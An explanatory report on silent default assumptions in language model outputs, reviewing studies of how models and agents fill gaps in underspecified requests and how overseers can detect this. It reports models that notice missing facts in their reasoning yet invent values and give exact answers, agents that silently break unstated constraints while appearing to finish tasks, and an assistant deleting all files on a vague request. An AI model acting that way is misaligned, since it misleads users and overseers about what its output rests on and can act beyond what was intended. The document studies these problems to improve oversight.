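# Silent default assumptions in language model outputs, and making them visible to overseers

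## What a silent default assumption is

A silent default assumption is a choice or fact that a language model's output depends on but that neither the request nor the output states. Almost every request leaves something out, and a model can fill the gap with a guess. Researchers have looked for such guesses in computer code, in legal and medical answers, and in the work of agents, which are language models that take many steps using tools such as web search or a command line. The guesses are mainly a problem for the overseer, the person or system that checks a model's output and can accept, correct or reject it.

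A small programming task shows how this happens. A user supplies a list of whole numbers and a target value, and asks a model to "find two numbers that add up to the target". Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, examines a seven-line solution to this task by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The code keeps a table of numbers so that it can look up the partner each number needs. Four of its choices have no basis in the request:

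- It returns the positions of the two numbers in the list, not the numbers themselves.
- It returns the first pair it meets, as though there could be only one.
- If no pair exists, it returns an empty list, where it could have raised an error.
- It spends memory on the table to save time. (A list of 10,000 numbers contains about 50 million pairs, and the table spares the code from trying them one by one.)

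In the list 4, 9, 1, 6, both 4 + 6 and 9 + 1 add up to the target of 10. A program that goes through the list once, adding each number to the table as it goes, finds 9 in the table when it reaches 1. It returns positions 1 and 2 (counting from zero, another convention the user never chose) and stops before reaching 6. A slower program that tries every partner for 4 before moving on returns positions 0 and 3. The seemingly technical choice of speed over memory can therefore change the answer when the one-pair assumption fails.

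### The definition

Wu defines an implicit assumption by three conditions: the prompt does not state the assumption, the code behaves as if it holds, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but lead to meaningfully different code. Wu counts code as meaningfully different if its observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the prompt allows. The third condition therefore excludes choices such as variable names, which the prompt also leaves open but which don't change anything a user could observe.

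An assumption is silent only if the output also doesn't mention it. If the output states the same choice where a reader can see it, it is a stated assumption. Adding the line "returns positions, and an empty list if there is no pair" above the code would state two of the four assumptions without changing what the program does.

Silent default assumptions also occur outside code. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who builds a trip advisor on a language model without specifying whether it should remind people about visas or warn them about the weather. An itinerary that doesn't mention visas suits a traveller who doesn't need one, but a traveller who does could be turned away at the border. If the request didn't give a nationality, the advice still depends on an assumed one, and a different nationality would call for different advice.

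When a model acts on an assumption, it can cause harm before anyone reads its output. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from agents' tasks, lists more ordinary examples. "Send the report to the team" does not specify which team, or whether to use email or chat. "List top customers" does not specify what makes a customer "top".

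The definition is less precise outside code. Anyone can run two programs on the same input and compare the results, but someone has to judge whether a difference between two pieces of advice is meaningful.

The definition also includes assumptions that turn out to be right. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task and checked how often models met them without being told to. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when a developer moved to another version of the same model, large drops in how often it met a requirement were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

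### Invented facts, false premises and harmless choices

Silent assumptions are easy to confuse with invented facts, often called hallucinations, but an answer that rests on a silent assumption may contain no false sentences. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, mention the lawyer who filed a brief written by ChatGPT that cited cases that did not exist. A database search exposes a hallucination like that because the text makes a false claim.

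Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing the two. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports from them. They removed limits of scope, blurred technical terms or dropped stated preferences from complete questions, then had another model score the answers against the complete versions. The scores fell substantially, but for the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly. The drop in scores is partly a result of the design, since an agent cannot apply a limit that nobody gave it. The citation result is more informative, because it means that an overseer who checked every reference would have found no more wrong with these reports than with reports on the complete questions.

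A false premise comes from the user. Suppose the user had written "given this *sorted* list" and the list was not in order. A model might then choose a method that only works on sorted lists, and the program would fail. The false claim is in the prompt, so the first part of Wu's definition rules it out. The remedy is also different, because the model would have to check the user's claim, and a silent assumption involves no such claim.

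Harmless choices are harder to separate. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of natural language as a replacement for programming languages, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) distinguish them by whether the speaker has a preference. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" would accept many results, so variation among them is not a failure. But if they ask for "professional styling", they have something in mind and trust the listener to work it out, so a wrong guess is a failure of communication.

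Two of their intermediate cases make this distinction hard to apply. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" has delegated the details but would still object to some ways of doing it. Some people discover a preference only when they see a result they dislike. So at the time of the request, the user may not know whether a choice is harmless, and the model may not be able to predict it.

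Pu and colleagues classify missing information by its effect on outcomes rather than by what the user had in mind. They remove a piece of information from a task and run agents on it several times. If the agents always fail, they call the gap outcome-critical. If some runs succeed and the end results vary, it is divergent. If the agents succeed and always reach the same end result, it is benign. In one set of office tasks, 146 of 233 altered versions were outcome-critical and only 15 were benign. The method favours details that look important and hard to guess, so these proportions are a poor guide to everyday requests. The labels also depend on the agents as much as on the tasks, since an agent that guesses better could turn an outcome-critical gap into a benign one.

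### Missing information and ambiguous wording

A request can leave out information or use words that have more than one meaning. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ambiguous wording makes it unclear which problem the user is posing, while with missing information the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are absent.

A request is missing essential information exactly when the situations consistent with it lead to different answers. In a guessing game, for example, the clue "it can swim" might leave a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle as possible answers. Knowing whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers is enough to tell them apart. A model that immediately answers "dolphin" has in effect assumed that the animal has no gills, lays no eggs and has no feathers.

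Huang and colleagues argue that missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings, but nothing in a request indicates that a fact is missing, and users seldom know what the model lacks. Results from *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, fit this argument. When the constraints on a task were missing altogether, every run that finished broke them, yet agents finished slightly more often than they did with full instructions and 5.2 percentage points more often than with ambiguous constraints.

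Pu and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. In their trials, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail sometimes let them notice that it was missing. Both groups' results could depend on whether the remaining request still reads as complete. An instruction to open a file is visibly incomplete without the file name, but the phrase "the file" hides the gap. Deleting a constraint often leaves no visible gap. In Pu and colleagues' own example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes, without the ages, a request for all users, which is complete but means something different. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

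Papers differ in what they mean by "underspecified". Huang and colleagues use it only for missing information, while *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) applies it both to questions with missing components and to questions with ambiguous words. This report uses the wider sense because both problems can lead a model to guess without saying so. An underspecified input is therefore a request that leaves out, or states ambiguously, information needed to answer it as the user meant.

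### Three responses to a gap

When a request leaves out a detail, a model can ask about it, state an assumption and continue, or make an assumption without saying so. Stoica and colleagues describe the first two as ways to disambiguate a request, and Wu credits them for this. In their example, a user who wants to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, asks, "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" A model that makes a silent assumption gives the flight time between the two European cities.

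The agent can ask the user which Venice and which Paris they mean, and how they want to travel, before it continues. The user's answer resolves the ambiguity, but Pu and colleagues note that asking interrupts the user, pauses the work, and reduces trust when the agent does it too often.

If the agent states its assumptions, it answers immediately that the *flying* time between Venice, *Italy*, and Paris, *France*, is an hour and fifty minutes. This answer is as useless to the user as the silent one, but she can see why and correct her question. Wu also points out that a clarifying question concerns what might matter, whereas a stated assumption concerns what the model has already decided. That helps only if the statement is accurate and someone reads it in time. A note saying "I assumed you no longer needed these files" is little help after the files have been deleted. For actions that are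 sensitive to the user's intent, OpenAI's 2025 guidance recommends clarifying questions where appropriate.

A model is often right to make an assumption without mentioning it, because few users want to approve every variable name or read a list of everything the model assumed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) calls for models that use good judgment where their instructions do not address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. It is hard to tell which gaps in the instructions a model can safely fill without saying so.

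### Why an overseer cares

An output built on a wrong assumption can look finished. *AM-Bench* scores separately whether an agent completed its task and whether the work complied with the constraints. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, in part because some agents stopped to request information, which an overseer would notice. When the constraints were unclear, compliance fell by 73.0 points but completion fell by only 2.1, so an overseer who checked only completion would have seen almost no difference.

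Tests may not expose a silent default. Stoica and colleagues distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the result. Whoever writes the second usually starts from the first, so both can have the same gap. If every test for the two-number program uses a list with exactly one valid pair, the program passes them all. The problem appears later, when another part of the software, written to handle an error, passes in a list with no valid pair and gets back an empty list. Wu calls code like this "working-but-wrong". In Wu's more serious example, a login system that protects stored passwords with MD5, a method broken long ago, can pass every functional test and still violate any modern security policy.

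### Precision, recall and the F1 score

The obvious remedy is elicitation, which means any method for getting a model to report what it assumed. Elicitation produces a list, and researchers score the list against a reference list of the assumptions that the output really contains. Precision is the share of reported assumptions that are correct. Recall is the share of reference assumptions that the report includes. The F1 score combines the two:

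F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference list for the two-number program holds the four assumptions given earlier, and a model reports three: that the code returns positions, that it returns an empty list when there is no pair, and that it needs a sorted list. The first two are correct, but the third is wrong because the code works on lists in any order. Precision is 2/3, or 0.67, and recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The F1 score is 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or about 0.57. When precision and recall differ, the F1 score is closer to the lower one, so a model cannot score well by reporting one safe assumption or by reporting everything it can think of.

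Wu uses these measures to score a system that extracts assumptions from generated code, and argues that recall usually matters more in code review, because a developer can quickly reject a spurious entry but may never find a missing one. Recall is also the closest measure of completeness, which is the share of an output's underlying assumptions that appear in the reported list. However, recall is only as reliable as the reference list used to calculate it, and an overseer at work does not have such a list. The F1 score also gives every assumption the same weight, so missing the MD5 password method lowers a model's score no more than missing the format of a return value.

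## How a model fills gaps from its training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. When the prompt leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, the probability of any one answer is a weighted average over the values that the fact could take:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over z of P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z)

Here z is the missing fact. P(z | prompt) is the weight the model gives to one value of that fact, given the prompt. P(answer | prompt, z) is the probability of the answer if the prompt had also stated that value. The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds whether or not anything inside the model represents the missing fact.

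Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a version of it to explain how a model picks up a task from examples. In their version, z is a hidden "concept" behind a document. A prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" puts most of the weight on nationality, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". They proved that, for a simplified kind of training text, the other concepts stop affecting the prediction once the prompt has enough examples.

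An underspecified prompt contains no examples from which the model could infer the missing fact, z. By Bayes' rule, P(z | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | z) × P(z). If users would write the same prompt whatever z was, the prompt carries no information about z, so P(z | prompt) equals P(z), which comes from training.

Suppose people ask a model how long to roast a chicken without giving its weight, and 60% of them have a medium bird, 30% a large one and 10% a small one. If the model always answers "about 90 minutes", meaning a medium bird, 40% of them get a time for the wrong size, and they can't tell this from the answer. Answering for the most common size is still the best a model can do with a single unqualified answer. If it picked a size at random in the same proportions, it would match the user only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. This assumes the model has the proportions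 right. If its training text was mostly about large birds, it might answer for those and be wrong for 70% of users.

Real models sometimes signal that information is missing, mostly by asking for it. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions with the person or thing each was about removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Of their 471 answers, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained hedges such as "I think" about as often as wrong answers to the complete ones. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caveats, so the 5.7% could be low for ordinary use.

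### Defaults that people would not choose

A model's default assumption can differ from a person's. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was asked "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" and told to answer in one word. It put nearly all its probability on "Yes". The question doesn't give the year, and a person would assume the most recent December. But most text that mentions Obama as president in some December is probably about the years when he was president.

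Small details of the prompt can change the probability of each answer. Asked whether Nazis ruled Germany on 7 December, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of about 100%, but for 12 December only about 20%. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the date may have suggested the year. The one-word limit also matters. When allowed a whole sentence to answer a similar question about Alabama in June, the model usually made clear that it was describing the past, so its assumption was no longer silent. These were informal trials on a few prompts, and GPT-4.1 is several generations old. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, gave "yes" a probability of about 50% for both December dates.

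Some of this behaviour appears before models are trained to follow instructions. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, tested six early models, most of which had learned only to predict text. The best of them, Mistral 7B, identified the less specific of two sentences in 74% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. But when the models had to interpret a vague sentence and nothing flagged the vagueness, they treated it much like its more specific version.

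### Requirements that developers leave out

How good a default is depends on what the user wanted, and Yang and colleagues measured this for developers who build products on language models. Their three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 requirements that human annotators thought important, drawn from published prompts, brainstorming by a model and an analysis of models' mistakes. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20 and omitted the rest. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often, which let them compare how often a model met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not. A script or another model checked the outputs, and agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time on average.

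Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. The figure usually quoted from the paper, 41.1%, is the share of cases where the default suited the developer at least 98% of the time. The other 58.9% are not all failures, because they would include a model that met a requirement in 95% of its outputs. The 41.1% figure is often misreported. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, describe it as how often models silently supply values for omitted facts and go on to answer.

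The share varied widely by kind of requirement. It was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning about the weather. This is roughly what the formula would predict. Nearly everyone wants a readable answer, so one default serves most people, while the need for a weather warning depends on the particular trip.

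Default behavior was also less stable than instructed behavior. The rate at which a model met a requirement varied across prompts more than twice as much when the requirement was unstated. After a change of model version, that rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements. GPT-4o's outputs, for example, were 48% less likely to be easy to skim in the August 2024 version than in the May version. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text could not have detected this change by checking whether the model followed their instructions.

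Developers are unlikely to catch such gaps by reading a few outputs. Yang and colleagues estimate the number that a developer must read to find a gap with probability p as

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × n)

where r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it there, and n is the chance that the developer notices. With r = 0.2, v = 0.5 and n = 1, finding the gap with 95% probability takes about 29 outputs. That is for one requirement, and the developer would have to start again after each change of model.

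Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. The average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, when the prompt contained 19. The researchers therefore built two prompt optimisers, which are programs that try variations of a prompt and keep the best. One rewrites the prompt using feedback on each requirement. The other searches for the subset of requirements worth stating and leaves the rest to the model's defaults.

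On Llama 3.3 70B, the two optimisers improved on the 19-requirement prompts by an average of 4.8 percentage points across all three tasks. The gain was about eight points or more for product descriptions but less than one for travel advice. The second optimiser also shortened the prompts by over 40%. It does this by relying on silent defaults, so the paper's evidence implies that someone would have to recheck its choices after every model update.

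### Whose situation the default fits

A developer can write down the missing requirement, but someone who asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" may not realise that the answer depends on their blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,580 questions from five datasets used to compare models. Three models all classified 1,881 of the questions as needing more context. The researchers then invented that context as follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes".

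GPT-4o answered questions without any context, and a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. These default answers best fitted Western cultural settings, middle-to-high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. The paper compares this to the "WEIRD" bias (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) that psychologists have found in their own samples. The evidence is weaker for the income and education parts of that label. On a sample of 75 questions, human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding that answers favour richer users rests mostly on one model's ratings. There were no human ratings for education, and the default answers suited people with a basic grasp of the topic better than experts.

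A newer test, *LUCid* (2026), supports the cultural part. When a question depended on location but didn't specify one, most of each model's answers assumed a Western setting. Models can also assume a country based on the language of the question. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) advises against this.

Malaviya and colleagues also asked people to choose between the answers of two models, with and without context. The table gives the percentage of questions each model won. The rest were ties.

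| Models compared | No context | Context for judges only | Context for models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |

Two of the three rankings reversed, but only when the models had the context too. A test without context measures which model's defaults people prefer, which seems to be weak evidence of which model uses the facts better when it has them. The human comparisons used just 100 questions per pair, but automated judges also reversed the first ranking when they evaluated the whole set.

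None of this establishes where the lean comes from. It could come from the training text, or from the stage of training in which people choose between pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects those choices but never reaches the system that learns from them. If the people judging the roasting times had the same mix of chickens as before, the answer for a medium bird would win most comparisons, and the model would learn to give it to everyone. But such training need not narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce answers that are more varied than the data they should match.

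### Why training can reward a guess

A model could avoid the problem by saying it lacks a fact, but much of its training gives it no reason to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, assuming a medium chicken, which is right 60% of the time, earns 0.6 points on average, and asking about its weight earns nothing. Asking becomes the better choice only if a wrong answer loses more than 1.5 points, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.

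Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, get much of their training on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. These problems nearly always contain everything needed to solve them, so a model can finish this training without meeting a problem where it should stop because information is missing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested whether such training has this effect. It assembled 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer because facts are missing, the premise is false or the answer is unknown. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The desired response is to abstain, which includes asking a clarifying question or adding a caveat. The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from.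 One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the same training had made s1.1 more accurate on questions that do have answers.

The evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and the model that judged the responses was right only 88% of the time. But the researchers also followed one open model, Tülu 3, through the stages of its training. Abstention when context was missing dropped sharply in the first stage, where the model learned to imitate example answers. The researchers suspect that the examples contained few questions with missing context. Abstention also fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy but left abstention the same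 or worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed in a similar test.

### Later tests of reasoning models

Later work has mostly confirmed the result. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, and told the models that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering in four of the six families, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning versions were also worse at abstaining than the 83 people in a parallel experiment. This is only a partial replication, since half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench and none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

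The models also often appear to notice the gap. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests, at most about a quarter of the written reasoning was enough to identify what was missing, and the models then carried on. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call whose price drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, with the earlier price left out. The last 20 minutes cost $4.00, but the total is $8.00 if the first 16 cost 25 cents each and $8.80 if they cost 30. A reasoning model typically writes that the first rate is missing, then makes one up and reports an exact total. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, still gave an answer more than 40% of the time when it had noticed a missing fact. An overseer who sees only the final answer cannot tell that the model noticed the gap.

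Li and Gu blame training that rewards a final answer, and two results support them. Adding a two-sentence instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions raised Qwen3-4B's abstention on them from 47.0% to 74.8% and barely changed its score on solvable ones, so the model could already recognise many of the gaps. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reports that reinforcement learning on problems with missing facts raised a larger Qwen3 reasoning model's abstention from 21.1% to 63.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore push a model towards either answering or abstaining, depending on what it rewards.

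It is unknown whether the 24% figure applies to the strongest current models, because nobody outside the laboratories has matching versions with and without the reasoning training. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a different kind of test, covers some newer commercial models. In runs where an agent should have held back, Claude Opus 4.7 did so 79.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the much older GPT-4o. However, GPT-5.5 held back less often (67.7%) than the earlier GPT-5 (73.2%).

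## Asking, stating an assumption, or proceeding in silence

A model has to notice a gap before it can ask about it or say how it filled it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. The test used 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Of these, 575 have more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Each model answered every question and, in a separate run, judged whether the question was ambiguous.

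Six of the models came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from the open-weight Qwen family. The paper's text lists the Anthropic models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one set of results in its appendix lists version 4.5 of both, so it is unclear which versions produced the figures. The table gives percentages for six of the ten models when they worked without retrieved documents.

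| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Unambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that drew a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

Nine of the ten models flagged more than half of the ambiguous questions, which is the "knowing" in the title. But they also flagged many questions that the dataset counts as clear. Qwen2.5 14B flagged the two kinds almost equally often, so its flags gave almost no information about which questions were ambiguous. The models' average accuracy across the two kinds was between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%. Some of the extra flags may be correct, since the people who labelled the dataset could have missed a reading. But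 GPT-4o flagged about 65% of even the questions that annotators had rewritten to have only one meaning. Most of these models seem to have had only a weak ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and a strong tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked.

The evidence that models don't show the ambiguity they detect is much clearer. GPT-4.1 flagged three-quarters of the 575 ambiguous questions, but when it had to answer them, it asked for clarification on about two. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often on unambiguous questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones, so its questions were not a response to ambiguity.

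The experiment's design limits what these rates mean. The models were instructed to answer directly, which discourages questions. The model that labelled the responses checked only for answers, refusals and clarifying questions. An answer that began "assuming you mean the 1982 film" would have counted as an ordinary answer, so the experiment can't separate stated assumptions from silent ones. The labels are also slightly inconsistent. They show GPT-4.1 answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refusing and almost never asking for clarification, but they classify only 91.7% of its responses as answers with no refusal or question, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

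### Newer models and internal signals

Newer models still seldom ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed details from them. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 10.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%. GPT-5.4 also asked for clarification on 5.1% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4.1, although the two experiments used different instructions.

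These models could ask more if told to, but not necessarily at the right times. A system prompt that encouraged questions raised how often Qwen3.5-27B asked from 2.0% to 47.2% on the vaguest requests, but also from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete requests. Training can do better, as a later section describes.

Some evidence suggests that a model's hidden state, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, can reflect a problem with the prompt even when the model answers as though there were none. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave models impossible tasks, such as computing cot(−540°), which is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. They found a single direction in the hidden state that separated impossible prompts from answerable ones before the model had written anything. Shifting the state one way along this direction made the models more likely to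 point out the problem, and shifting it the other way made them less likely to do so.

That direction was nearly perpendicular to the one involved in refusing harmful requests, so Du and Hu conclude that the signal exists but isn't connected to the behaviour that would stop the model from answering. The same may not be true of missing information, because whether a question is missing any depends on the context. "Who played Annie?" is a complete question to someone who has just been talking about the 1982 film, whereas the cotangent is undefined for everyone.

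### How retrieved documents suppress questions

Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages added to each question. Averaged over the models, the passages raised accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models also asked fewer clarifying questions. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%, and no model's rate rose. The other models already asked so rarely that a further drop amounts to a few responses.

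The effect on judgment is better evidence. Six of the ten models flagged fewer ambiguous questions when they had the passages, even though a passage that mentions three versions of *Annie* ought to make the ambiguity easier to spot. GPT-4o dropped from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't use it to check how many answers there are.

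*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found a similar effect in models that run their own searches. It compared nine models with and without a search tool on underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" Without search, the models withheld a definite answer 27.7% of the time on average, including when they asked for clarification, such as which Georgia the user meant. With search, the average fell to 22.0%, and the rate fell for seven of the nine models.

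Giving a model a document can make it more likely to decline to answer. In *CLADE* (2026), three small models read a page that either said nothing relevant or gave only the broad category of the answer. They declined 28.5 percentage points more often with the irrelevant page than with no page, but only 14.7 points more often with the page that gave the category. Many of the extra answers they gave with that page, compared with the irrelevant one, were wrong. Models seem to become overconfident when a document looks as though it nearly answers the question, and search tools are designed to find such documents.

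### Deep research agents with incomplete questions

We might therefore expect deep research agents to ask very little, because they read many documents on every task. Wen and colleagues' October 2026 study tested this using questions with missing information, modelled on real gaps. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks and reworded their questions until they were satisfied with the answer. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information missing from the first.

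In 45% of those 176 pairs, the first question left out a limit of scope, such as a period or a population. In 37% it left out a technical term, and in 33% it left out a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Some questions left out more than one. The researchers then used a model to remove these kinds of detail from the benchmark questions and checked the results by hand. GPT-4o distinguished the rewritten questions from ones people had written with 58% accuracy in one run and 54% in another, so the rewrites were fairly realistic. But they reflect the habits of only three people using one tool.

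The three agents were DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same tools as DR Tulu. Removing all the details lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing only the preferences usually made little difference.

One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the operation was left out, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another case, a question about treating a zeolite with sodium hydroxide was changed to one about treating "a mineral adsorbent" with "a base", but the agent recovered the missing details and still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites.

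Citations supported the claims about as well when questions were incomplete as when they were complete, but many were poor in both cases. Only about half of the documents that DR Tulu cited supported its claims, whether or not the question was complete. For GPT-5.4, the share was 71% with complete questions and 69% with the least specified ones.

Wen and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 mini to sort the responses into three groups. In "Ask" responses, the agent asked the user for clarification. In "Assume" responses, it recognised the gap and went ahead on an explicit assumption, and in "Unaware" responses it gave no sign of noticing the gap. The model's labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the percentage of runs in each group when all the removable details were missing from the question.

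| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
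| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

The two agents trained specifically for research almost never asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 asked more often, but mainly when nearly everything was missing. When a question lacked only a limit on scope, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7% of runs, though this was the most common gap in the real questions.

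The labels describe visible behaviour, so an agent labelled Unaware may have noticed the gap without writing about it. They are based on both the agent's recorded reasoning and its final report, so an assumption counted under Assume may appear only in the reasoning, where someone who reads only the report would not see it. The Assume figures are therefore an upper limit on how often a reader of the report would have seen the assumption.

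The agents' searches suggest where the guesses came from. When scope was missing, a larger share of the words in their search queries did not come from the user's question, earlier searches, or any document they had read. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were relying on what they had learned in training.

### Why the runs with stated assumptions scored worse

In three of the four conditions (scope, terminology, preferences, or everything removed), the runs labelled Assume lost more quality than the runs labelled Unaware. The agents chose when to state an assumption, and as Wen and colleagues suggest, they were probably more likely to do so when the gap was large and hard to fill. The difference therefore doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse.

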